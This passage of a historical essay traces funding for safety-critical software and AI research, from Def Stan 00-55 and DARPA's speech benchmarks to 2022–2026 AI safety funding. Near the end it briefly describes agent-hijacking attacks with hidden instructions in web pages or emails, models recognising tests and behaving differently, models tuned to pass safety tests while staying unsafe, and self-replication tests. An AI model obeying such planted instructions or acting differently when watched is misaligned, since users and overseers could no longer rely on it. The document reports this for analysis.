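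The ministry expected 00-56 to guide suppliers on software as well, but Jolliffe (2014) reports in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that useful guidance proved "elusive". Engineers kept downloading the obsolete 00-55, and it remained one of the most popular defence standards. The ministry brought 00-55 back with a new text in 2014 and issued further versions in 2016 and 2021 under the title *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems*.

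Leveson thinks standards should never name specific techniques, because techniques go out of date and revising a standard can take a decade. The history of 00-55 partly supports her. Industry resisted its insistence on formal methods most, but buyers and suppliers missed the detailed rules when the ministry removed them. Her more serious objection is that almost all accidents involving software come from faulty requirements, while nearly all standards concentrate on whether the program meets its requirements. If she is right, the important line of research that 00-55 kept going for decades dealt with the smaller part of the problem.

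### The Safety-Critical Systems Club

The club that the trade department helped to start in 1991 was a cheaper way to keep a field together. The department and SERC contracted two professional bodies, the British Computer Society and the Institution of Electrical Engineers, to run it, and the Newcastle branch of the Centre for Software Reliability did the work. Tom Anderson and Joan Atkinson managed the club for its first twenty-five years. In their history, *View From The Desk*, Anderson and Atkinson (2022) recall that the public money shrank over three years and that the club had to meet set targets and support itself by the end of that period.

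The Safety-Critical Systems Club has funded itself since 1994, with continuing help from the Health and Safety Executive. Its first meeting, in July 1991, attracted 256 people and had to move to a larger room. No later event has drawn as many. By January 1995 the club had about 2,500 members. Over the next two decades individual membership fell to around 750, but employers enrolled about 700 more people through discounted group memberships.

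Anderson and Atkinson found that the club's costs were easy to predict but its income was not. Speakers rarely asked for travel money. One-day seminars barely covered their expenses, and most of the surplus came from an annual three-day symposium and from companies that paid to exhibit there, whose products and services the delegates needed for their jobs. So the club depended on employers who would send staff to a conference because their industry had to show that its systems were safe.

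The Safety-Critical Systems Club moved to the University of York in 2016. In December 2020 it became a community interest company, a type of company that must serve a community rather than private shareholders. It spreads knowledge and writes guidance, which costs far less than running a laboratory. Its survival shows that a professional community can fund itself through fees, but fees on this scale could not have paid for DATUM.

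Anderson and Atkinson's centre also ran an older, related club, the Software Reliability and Metrics Club, which closed in 2005 after 68 events. It covered a broader subject and served many of the same kinds of people, but no regulator required companies to show that their ordinary office software was reliable.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In the United States, the best-known critics of military AI worked without government money. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as an electronic mailing list for people worried about computers and nuclear war. Members' dues and donations paid for it. Three members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, all researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, wrote an assessment of Strategic Computing that Communications of the ACM printed in 1985. Ornstein had helped build the first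 switching computers for DARPA's ARPANET.

They argued that AI systems fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and that war is full of such situations. DARPA could not test a battle management system under realistic conditions without a war. They also saw a self-reinforcing process in which faster weapons leave people less time to decide, so commanders hand more decisions to computers, and the other side speeds up in response. They thought the promise of AI gave a false sense of security by making a dangerous degree of automation look manageable.

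DARPA based its case for the programme on the same facts. In its 1983 plan, it accepted that battles were becoming faster and less predictable, and that existing military software was too rigid to cope. It proposed AI as the solution, arguing that a system that could reason would adapt where an ordinary program could not. It also said that defence against nuclear missiles would probably require almost complete reliance on automated systems. CPSR opposed building such a defence because of this reliance, which DARPA treated as a reason to make the computers more intelligent.

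The programme's results supported the critics on the technical question. Even tree shadows on a test road had caused errors in Martin Marietta's robot vehicle. DART, the logistics planner that worked well in 1990, was a much safer use of AI because officers could examine a plan and reject it before anything moved. CPSR's larger fear, of nuclear forces under automatic control, remained untested because DARPA never came close to building such a system.

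Smith took the argument further in a 1985 essay on the limits of proof. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification is based on a model of the world, and no proof can show that the model is right. His example was from 1960, when an American early-warning radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. The computers had worked as designed, but the designers had not accounted for the moonrise. Smith reached his conclusion by argument, and Leveson later drew much the same one from thirty years of accident reports.

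CPSR had little visible effect on DARPA's budget. It turned next to President Reagan's missile defence programme, then increasingly to privacy and civil liberties. In 1994 its Washington office became the basis of the separate Electronic Privacy Information Center, which is still active. CPSR dissolved in 2013, twenty years after Strategic Computing ended. Members' dues had protected it from DARPA's cuts, but AI was not its main concern for most of those twenty years.

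### How far outside users explain what survived

The evidence supports the hypothesis in one respect. Research on safety-critical software received new funding soon after the Alvey programme, and its institutions still exist. The Centre for Software Reliability has received millions of pounds from industry, charities and government. Explanation research, which relied on DARPA to fund its most ambitious project, had no comparable lasting support.

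Part of this difference comes from the choice of comparison. Safety-critical software was never a branch of AI, so a fall in AI funding could not hurt it directly. A fairer test would compare two groups that both worked on AI, one with outside users and one without. Research on checking expert systems comes closest to the first, since it attracted NASA and a nuclear regulator, but it had still faded by about 2000. Research on explanation comes closest to the second, and it lasted into the early 1990s. Outside users may have kept the research on checking going for several more years, but two cases can't establish that.

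Demand from users also rose and fell. The defence ministry withdrew its own standard for nine years, and the FDA's interest weakened after the Therac-25 repairs. This outside demand was steadier than DARPA's enthusiasm for AI, but it still depended on particular officials' decisions and on how recently something had gone wrong.

The expert-system community provides a counterexample. Donald Michie founded the British Computer Society's specialist group on expert systems in 1980. Shadbolt told the group's ninth annual conference that Alvey's network was collapsing month by month, yet the group still holds a conference every year, now as the society's specialist group on AI. It had no regulator behind it and no hazardous industry to serve, but its members paid to attend. Steady income from many small payers may therefore explain the safety club's survival just as well as its links with outside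 users do.

The surviving groups are also the easiest to find. A safety team that lost its grant in 1992 and dispersed would have left a few conference papers but no later history of its work. Counting only the survivors therefore makes safety work look more durable than it was, and the same bias applies to the AI groups.

Outside users seem to have been best at preserving work on hazards they already faced. For most of the 1990s and 2000s, those hazards were in aircraft, reactors, trains and medical devices, which contained little AI, so safety engineers had little reason to study it. They began studying it when it appeared in their own industries. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, now leads a research programme on robots and other autonomous systems, including those that use machine learning. Writing in *Safe, Ethical & Sustainable* (McDermid, 2022), he admits that his profession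 has perhaps not been good enough at influencing people in power. By May 2025, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025) had published an article on adapting car safety standards to AI, more than thirty years after the club's first meeting.

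## Shared tests of speech and language systems after 1985

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, wrote a letter to an acoustics journal that hurt speech recognition in America much as the Lighthill report later hurt AI in Britain. He accused speech researchers of living on money from people dazzled by the idea of speech recognition. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote. Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor, and in 1966 a committee he chaired had persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, thinks the letter did even more damage than the committee's report.

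He also criticised the researchers' methods, calling their work "an experience, not an experiment". He said a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything that others could build on.

In the late 1980s, while DARPA was cutting funding for expert systems, it ran shared tests of speech recognisers that addressed this complaint. Mark Liberman and Kenneth Church, two prominent researchers in speech recognition, credit the tests with reviving the field. If they are right, disappointment with AI can sometimes help research on evaluation.

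### The disputed test of the 1970s

DARPA ignored Pierce at first. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council, he committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers recommended a target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room.

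Carnegie Mellon's system, HARPY, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had worked out all the details of the test beforehand, and the groups and DARPA's managers argued about how to interpret the results. Some managers decided that the programme had failed, and DARPA cancelled the second five years. A questioner raised this cut with Ohlander at the 1984 panel.

Companies kept speech recognition research going until DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group used statistics from large amounts of speech and text to find the most probable sentence. The group compared methods by scoring them automatically on fixed recordings. James and Janet Baker had developed a similar statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon under DARPA's programme. They moved to IBM, then to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982 when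 Exxon left the business. Dragon won its first DARPA contract in 1986. The statistical approach survived about eight years without its main public sponsor only because a few firms hoped to sell the results.

### How the common evaluations worked

In Liberman's account, Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986 and adopted Jelinek's way of comparing methods. Wayne extended it to a contest between research groups, known as common evaluation. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) argues that no other sort of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. The tests were hard to fake, so they reassured officials who remembered Pierce's letter.

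The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, ran the tests. David Pallett was in charge of them there. The main early task was Resource Management, in which people read out sentences about naval ships, using a vocabulary of 991 words. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, describes how it worked:

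1. Groups trained their systems on shared recordings. For the June 1988 test they agreed on a standard set of 72 speakers for systems meant to understand anyone, and left out the people whose voices were in the test.
2. The bureau chose test recordings that it had not used before, and held back others for later years.
3. Each group ran its system on the test recordings. A standard program then compared the output with the correct transcripts and calculated a score.
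4. The groups met, usually twice a year, to report their results and explain their methods.

The usual score is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

The reference is the correct transcript. Suppose somebody says "list all ships near the port" and the system prints "list ships near the old fort". It has deleted "all", inserted "old" and substituted "fort" for "port". The reference has six words, so these three errors give a word error rate of 3/6, or 50 per cent.

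Pallett gives the best results in October 1987 as 2.5 per cent substitutions, 2.5 per cent insertions and 1.5 per cent deletions, for a word error rate of 6.5 per cent. A grammar helped these systems by limiting which words could follow which. With the word-pair grammar that became standard in 1988, the task was about as hard as choosing among 60 equally likely words at each point. Without a grammar, a system could get 78 per cent substitutions, 75 per cent insertions and 1.5 per cent deletions, for a word error rate of 154.5 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because a system can insert any number of extra words.

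The scoring was also flawed. The program lined up the two sentences in the way that gave the lowest total penalty, and it penalised one substitution less than a deletion plus an insertion. Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, simulated a very poor system that had actually deleted 26.9 per cent of the words, but the program reported only 0.16 per cent as deleted. The distortion was tiny for good systems, so the rankings at the top were probably sound.

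Pallett also admitted mistakes in choosing the recordings. In March 1987 he took the first 25 sentences on each person's tape for one part of the test, although people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session. That October, to show progress, he included 40 sentences that one group's system had got wrong in March, but nobody finished the analysis. Because the bureau published details like these, other researchers could find and correct the faults, which they could not easily do with a demonstration.

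Once systems did well on a task, DARPA moved to a harder one. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) describes a trial of a test based on the *Wall Street Journal*. A few years later, some recognisers had vocabularies of more than 65,000 words. Error rates on different tasks therefore can't be compared directly, and long-term progress is easier to see within a single task.

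English telephone conversations are much harder to transcribe than sentences read aloud. The best word error rate on them fell by 53 per cent in about five years, to 15.2 per cent in the mid-2000s, which implies that it started at about 32 per cent. The most accurate system in NIST's 2003 test had an error rate of 20.4 per cent. A year later IBM achieved 16.1 per cent on the same recordings, partly through better methods and partly because it had about ten times as much training data.

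### Message understanding and TREC

The method soon spread from speech to written text. In 1987 the navy's research centre in San Diego began organising the Message Understanding Conferences, which tested whether programs could pull facts out of messages. The first conference did not score the programs on a common measure. By the third, in 1991, each program had to read news reports about terrorism in Latin America and fill in a form for every attack, naming the attackers, targets and victims.

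Word error rate does not suit a task like this, so the organisers measured recall and precision. Recall is the share of the correct entries that a system finds, and precision is the share of its entries that are correct. If a form should have ten entries and a system fills in eight, six of them correctly, its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. A system can raise its recall by filling in more entries, but its precision will usually fall.

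NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to do the same for search. Researchers had been testing search methods for about thirty years, but Language Log's *TREC* (2025) quotes Donna Harman, who led the project, complaining that groups had made no concerted effort to use the same data and measures. Most earlier work had used hundreds or thousands of documents. Harman wanted a million, of half a dozen types, to show that the methods could work on a commercial scale. Her colleagues had to collect truckloads of old computer tapes, convert the formats and obtain the legal rights.

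No judge could read a million documents for every query, so TREC's judges read only those that at least one system had ranked highly. TREC normally counts the rest as irrelevant. This makes the test practical, but a system with a very unusual method can lose credit for finding a relevant document that nobody has judged.

Twenty-eight groups took part in the first conference. Methods that analysed language did no better or worse than simpler statistical ones, which would have been hard to establish if each group had chosen its own documents. TREC has outlasted the DARPA programmes of its early years, and NIST (2026) counts the December 2025 meeting as the thirty-fourth. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* lists many later evaluations, including speaker recognition from 1996 and machine translation from 2001.

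### Whether the tests brought back the money

DARPA resumed large-scale support in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, about three years before the first Resource Management tests. These dates do not fit the claim that Wayne's tests restarted the funding.

Wayne also seems to have had less to do with the first tests than the tributes suggest. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann 1986) describes a DARPA workshop in February 1986 at which the programme manager, Navy Commander Allen Sears, announced that Pallett would manage performance evaluation. Sears was still in charge in March 1987, when groups reported the first Resource Management results (DARPA, *Speech Recognition*, 1987). Neither volume's foreword mentions Wayne. He may still have influenced the plans from elsewhere, and he may deserve the credit for what the tests later became.

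Church's claim that nothing else could have been funded is also too strong, at least for AI in general. DARPA was funding a robot vehicle and a pilot's adviser at the time, and it judged both largely by demonstrations. Even Sears told the speech researchers in 1986 to keep "a relevant demonstration of results" in mind.

Disappointment did shape the tests, however. The National Research Council says that DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on careful rules for the new programme because of the dispute over the 1970s one. That dispute is a more direct cause than Pierce's letter, which was nearly twenty years old. It also shows that measurement alone does not protect a field, since the 1970s programme had numerical targets and an argument about whether HARPY had met them helped to end it.

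There is better evidence that the tests helped speech researchers keep their funding. Liberman argues that the tests showed gradual progress, which could justify steady funding for decades before the technology had a widely popular use. This fits Jack Schwartz's decision to spare speech recognition from his cuts.

But speech recognition had other advantages. Staff from the CIA and the National Security Agency attended the 1986 workshop, and intelligence agencies have an obvious use for software that can transcribe recordings. Faster computers and larger collections of data were also making the systems better. According to a summary in AAAI's magazine, Liberman and Wayne later attributed the progress to these improvements, along with strong multiyear funding and the shared tests. The progress can't fully explain why funding stayed steady if that funding helped to produce it.

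Liberman and Church know the subject well, but they are not neutral. Liberman helped to assemble the documents for TREC, Church was an early champion of statistical methods, and obituaries and tributes tend to give one person the credit. Written language also did worse than speech. DARPA's separate programme for it within Strategic Computing had ended by 1991, four years after the first Message Understanding Conference, although part of the work moved into speech. Shared tests probably strengthened the case for a field that officials already had reasons to support.

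The shared tests also reduced the field's dependence on DARPA. A group without a contract could obtain the data, take part and learn from the others. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1994) reported that volunteers from Canada, France, Germany and Britain joined DARPA's contractors in the 1993 speech tests. Researchers who at first complained that the tests were like going back to kindergarten later began to test their own systems every hour.

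### What the tests left out

Hourly testing encourages small improvements to a method that already works. The National Research Council noted that groups quickly adopted whatever had done best, which may have narrowed the range of approaches. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises a similar argument by Koch and Peterson about modern machine learning. When scientists need a record score to publish in a prestigious venue, refining a proven method is their safest choice. Koch and Peterson partly blame this for the rapid decline of several alternatives to deep learning after about 2014.

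The effect of the tests is hard to separate from the success of statistical methods. Many of the language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember benchmarks taking over in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as statistical models were displacing hand-written rules. One of them blames Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, for making numerical results a condition of funding, and remembers DARPA's earlier grants paying for wild ideas that might be a breakthrough. If these memories are accurate, the worst narrowing of research came more than a decade after the first tests, when funders and reviewers used scores to decide who received money and attention.

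A common evaluation can also be designed to encourage variety. Harman said the purpose of TREC was to compare a much wider range of techniques than any single group would try, and she did not want it to pick a winner.

All of these tests simplified the real task. The speech tests of 1987 included "live talkers", who visited the laboratories and spoke directly to the systems. The organisers dropped the visits in 1988 because they took a lot of effort and produced scores similar to those from recordings. Voorhees (2019) defends this kind of simplification in *The Evolution of Cranfield*, arguing that TREC's approach succeeded largely because of its limitations, since an abstract task is cheaper to test and applies to many kinds of search. This is a good argument when the abstract task resembles the real one closely enough, but speech engineers had a rule of thumb that a system made two to four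 times as many errors in the field as in an evaluation.

### Performance tests and safety tests

AI researchers are having some of these arguments again. Dhar (2026) writes that as language models exhausted many of the common benchmarks, researchers began to question what the results indicate. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces today's benchmarks to DARPA's method and argues that scientists now use them to justify claims they were not designed to support. The claim that a system is safe would be a particularly ambitious example.

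Sceptical funders may still pay for measurement, as DARPA did. But speech tests measured something that researchers, sponsors and users all wanted to improve. A safety test may delay a product, so the product's developer has less reason to take part or to share the results.

An average score is also less informative about safety than about speech recognition. A word error rate is an average, and a dictation system with a low error rate is useful because its user can correct the occasional mistake. The Therac-25 would also have had an excellent average score over a sample of treatments, because it treated most of its patients correctly. Safety evaluators have to search for rare failures like its overdoses, because even a large random sample may not contain any.

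Safety tests also often lack a reference to score against. A listener can write down what was said in a recording, but nobody can produce a similar record of what an AI system would do if it had a chance to deceive its operators. Current language models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which no speech recogniser of the 1980s could do.

Repeated testing helped speech researchers reduce their error rates, but a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model to pass one safety test may produce a model that passes it and is still unsafe in situations the test does not cover. Safety evaluators therefore need new hidden tests, much as Pallett needed new recordings, and a single grant to build a benchmark does not pay for them.

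## Recent losses of safety funding and staff, 2022–2026

Safety researchers have lost money, colleagues and political support several times since 2022, though never because of a general disappointment with AI. A large charitable fund closed when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. The British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and OpenAI broke up a series of safety teams. The losses of money, losses of staff and changes to the research agenda were fairly separate events.

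### The end of the FTX Future Fund

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reports that the fund's staff had committed more than $160 million by 1 September, and that "regrantors", outsiders who each had a budget to give away, had committed another $50 million. The fund's June total already included regrants, so ChainCatcher may have counted them twice, and $160 million is the safer figure.

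In June, AI accounted for only 15 per cent of the money, or about $20 million across 76 grants. Regrantors had chosen 60 of these, which averaged about $180,000 each. The direct damage to safety research therefore fell largely on individuals and small projects, which tend to have little money in reserve.

The Future Fund's grantees had almost no warning, unlike researchers under the five-year Alvey Programme. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 and wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The staff gave no total for the unpaid grants.

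Grantees who had already received their money also faced problems. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers were still waiting for promised funds while others were trying to repay theirs before a court could order it. American bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company pay its creditors by recovering some of what it gave away beforehand, which is known as a clawback. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* adds that some grantees were unsure whether it was ethical to keep money that might belong to FTX's customers.

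The administrators' lawyers pursued the largest donations first and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering. Even so, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, many people who had received less than $50,000 got letters asking for it back. By the time of that report, the administrators had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, a total that covers all of FTX's charitable giving, not just AI. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruism organisations, repaid all $26.8 million it had received. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money.

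Groups that had already spent their grants were in a worse position. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the AI Alignment Forum, had received around $4 million and spent nearly all of it on the agreed projects. Lightcone says it offered the administrators about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in reserves, and that they refused without a counter-offer.

Uncertainty over FTX grants lasted much longer than the collapse itself. In October 2023 FTX's administrators asked a court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX paid the group at least $6.5 million. The deadline for new claims did not pass until November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. For two years, a grantee that still held FTX money could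 not safely count it towards its runway, the time it could operate on its reserves and committed income.

### The emergency support

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the obvious funder to step in. The foundation gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It first paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it promised to honour existing grants and prevent damaging disruption to its main grantees, but said it would have to become more selective because many more groups now needed its money and its own capital had fallen with the stock market. Berger later disclosed in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the foundation's available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022.

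Within weeks Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees, asking them to fill in a short form and attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* said that Open Philanthropy would consider the benefits of continuity but would judge these applicants by the same standard as everyone else, so a sizeable fraction might be rejected. Open Philanthropy did not expect to insure anyone against clawbacks. A smaller organisation, Nonlinear, ran a separate emergency fund.

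To set its new standard, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the grants it had made in these fields over the previous eighteen months, along with some of FTX's. By value, about 40 per cent of its own grants would still have qualified outright, and another 30 per cent under certain conditions. Open Philanthropy stressed that it expected its spending in these fields to stay level or rise. Competition for the money had nevertheless become much harder, and one foundation's unpublished ranking now had a large influence on which lines of research continued.

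Information about what happened to the grantees over the following year is patchy. Open Philanthropy paid $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees change careers, and lists its grants to affected organisations separately. The career grants show that some people had to find other work, but not how many left safety research. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy wrote that the Future Fund had left "a sizable funding gap" in AI risk and pandemic prevention. By then, Open Philanthropy's own assets had recovered half their losses.

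Some new groups started during the gap with very little money. Manifund, a small grant-making platform, began using regrantors for AI safety in 2023, as the Future Fund had done the year before. Manifund gave $2.06 million to projects across all its causes that year, about a tenth of what the Future Fund had given to AI alone by June 2022. In August 2023, four of its regrantors gave $143,000 in initial funding to Timaeus, a new group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Timaeus later merged into a larger organisation, Resolution, which won a $160 million grant.

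Manifund treats its $143,000 as an investment and calculates that the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total. This is a fundraising argument, and the page selects Manifund's best results. A later grant shows that another funder was impressed, but it is not a return that Manifund can spend. It is easier to accept the simpler claim that a small grant at the right time can keep a few people working long enough for a bigger funder to notice them. Joseph Bloom had worked independently for six months when Manifund's regrantors gave him $25,000 in July 2023. The grant paid for six more months of research on the inner workings of language models, and he now leads work on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute.

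### Two government institutes change their names

The British government founded Bloom's employer in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced AI systems. The United States set up an institute with the same name inside NIST, the standards agency that had run DARPA's speech tests. In February 2025 Vice-President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute.

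Kyle promised that its work would not change. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The announcement included no cut to its funding.

The institute's published work mostly supports Kyle's promise, and its alignment research grew after its name stopped mentioning safety. Under the old name, in May 2024, it reported tests of five language models, covering chemical and biological knowledge, hacking, the ability to act independently, and how easily users could get round the models' safeguards. It also released Inspect, free software for running such tests. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without permission. Its staff must have begun RepliBench under the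 old name, so later work is better evidence. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered self-replication and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

Researchers had chosen the name IKBS, but ministers chose the new names in 2025 to announce their own priorities. The American change went further than the British one.

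President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, left in early February and later joined Anthropic. According to news reports that month, NIST was about to dismiss around 500 recently hired employees, which could have removed much of the young institute's staff. Reports in March put the actual number at 73, and it is unclear how many of them worked on AI. The same month, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with outside research partners, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asking partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

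In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test AI systems for risks to cybersecurity and for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but it would also assess foreign systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

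Tests of "agent hijacking" allow a direct comparison of the institute's work before and after the change of administration. In these attacks, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI system to read and obey. In January 2025, just before Trump took office, the institute reported that its new attacks on an Anthropic model succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack. In September CAISI used hijacking tests to compare American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party.

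The technical skill had clearly survived. But the January work gave developers guidance on finding weaknesses in their own systems, while the September evaluation was mainly a warning to buyers about a foreign competitor. CAISI still did some of the older kind of work. In the same month, OpenAI thanked it for finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. In both countries, research on fairness seems to have lost the most from the new agenda, while research on hacking and weapons was easy to describe as security.

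### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's rapid growth did not guarantee resources for its safety staff. In July 2023 the company created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

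The company said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. But Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported soon afterwards that the team had never received the promised share. If that is right, the team was short of resources before it lost its staff, even though nobody had cut OpenAI's overall budget.

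Much of the expertise moved to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar research, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic that August. Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November and later joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief.

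OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". The team was probably not a successor to Superalignment, although Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* calls it the apparent successor. Ftrain quotes TechCrunch's description of a team meant to communicate the mission to staff and the public. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* also refers to a separate Alignment team, which had its own research blog and was advertising for staff to work on getting AI systems to follow human intentions. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore weak evidence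 that OpenAI was abandoning technical alignment research.

The changes in the summer of 2026 affected the technical work more directly. In July Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already ran alignment research. In a memo that WIRED obtained, he explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them closer together, which put more demands on safety work. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation, as did Achiam, who planned to continue working on safe AI outside the major laboratories, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Several business executives left around the same time, so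 the safety staff were part of a wider turnover.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied it, but TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both sides agree on much of what happened. Senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

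This arrangement might work better, because risk assessors who sit beside the engineers can influence a model earlier. It also makes it harder for outsiders to know who can object to a release. In early August, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The company could therefore still act on a warning, but it has not said who made the decision, and one case is not enough to judge the new structure.

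Shortage of money can't explain any of this. TNW puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion when the Preparedness reports appeared.

### How far these losses resemble a crash

Leike and Schulman could continue their work at Anthropic because it was hiring. If investors had been abandoning the whole industry, Anthropic might have been cutting its own safety staff. We can therefore infer little from the departures from OpenAI about how many researchers would stay in the field if AI funding fell across the industry. The departures do show that a company can weaken a safety team without cutting its total research budget, and managers seem unlikely to protect such a team better when money is short.

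FTX's grantees were also lucky in their timing, because those who lost grants were looking for work at the start of an AI boom. Investors had put less money into AI start-ups and other technology companies in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after FTX went bankrupt, and interest in AI and its dangers then grew rapidly.

The FTX case does resemble a crash in one respect, because the market fall of 2022 reduced Open Philanthropy's assets in the same year that FTX's grantees needed its help. Both donors' wealth depended heavily on technology and financial markets, so having two donors protected researchers less than it seemed to. Open Philanthropy could still maintain spending because it had planned to make its capital last for decades. A group that depended on a donor with smaller reserves, or on a technology company's profits, would not have had that protection.

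The renamed institutes are the least useful guide to a crash, because the politicians who changed their agendas were enthusiastic about AI. The institutes kept testing partly because ministers still wanted to know about weapons and hacking, which would remain dangerous even if investors lost interest in AI. Neither renaming shows whether a finance ministry would keep paying for those tests during a slump.

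## Who pays for AI safety research in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety research, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. An unknown but probably large part of the field's income now depends on the value of AI companies, as does most of the new money researchers hope to receive from 2027.

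### What the largest donor pays for

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, which tries to prevent an AI system from doing harm even if it is working against its operators. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years, more than double what it received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four.

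These three grants add up to nearly 30 per cent of a year's total of $1 billion. Redwood's grant is worth about $35 million a year and Epoch's about $23 million, but the foundation presumably counts each in full in the year it approves the grant, so a year's commitments are a poor guide to that year's spending. The foundation gives no period for the Resolution grant.

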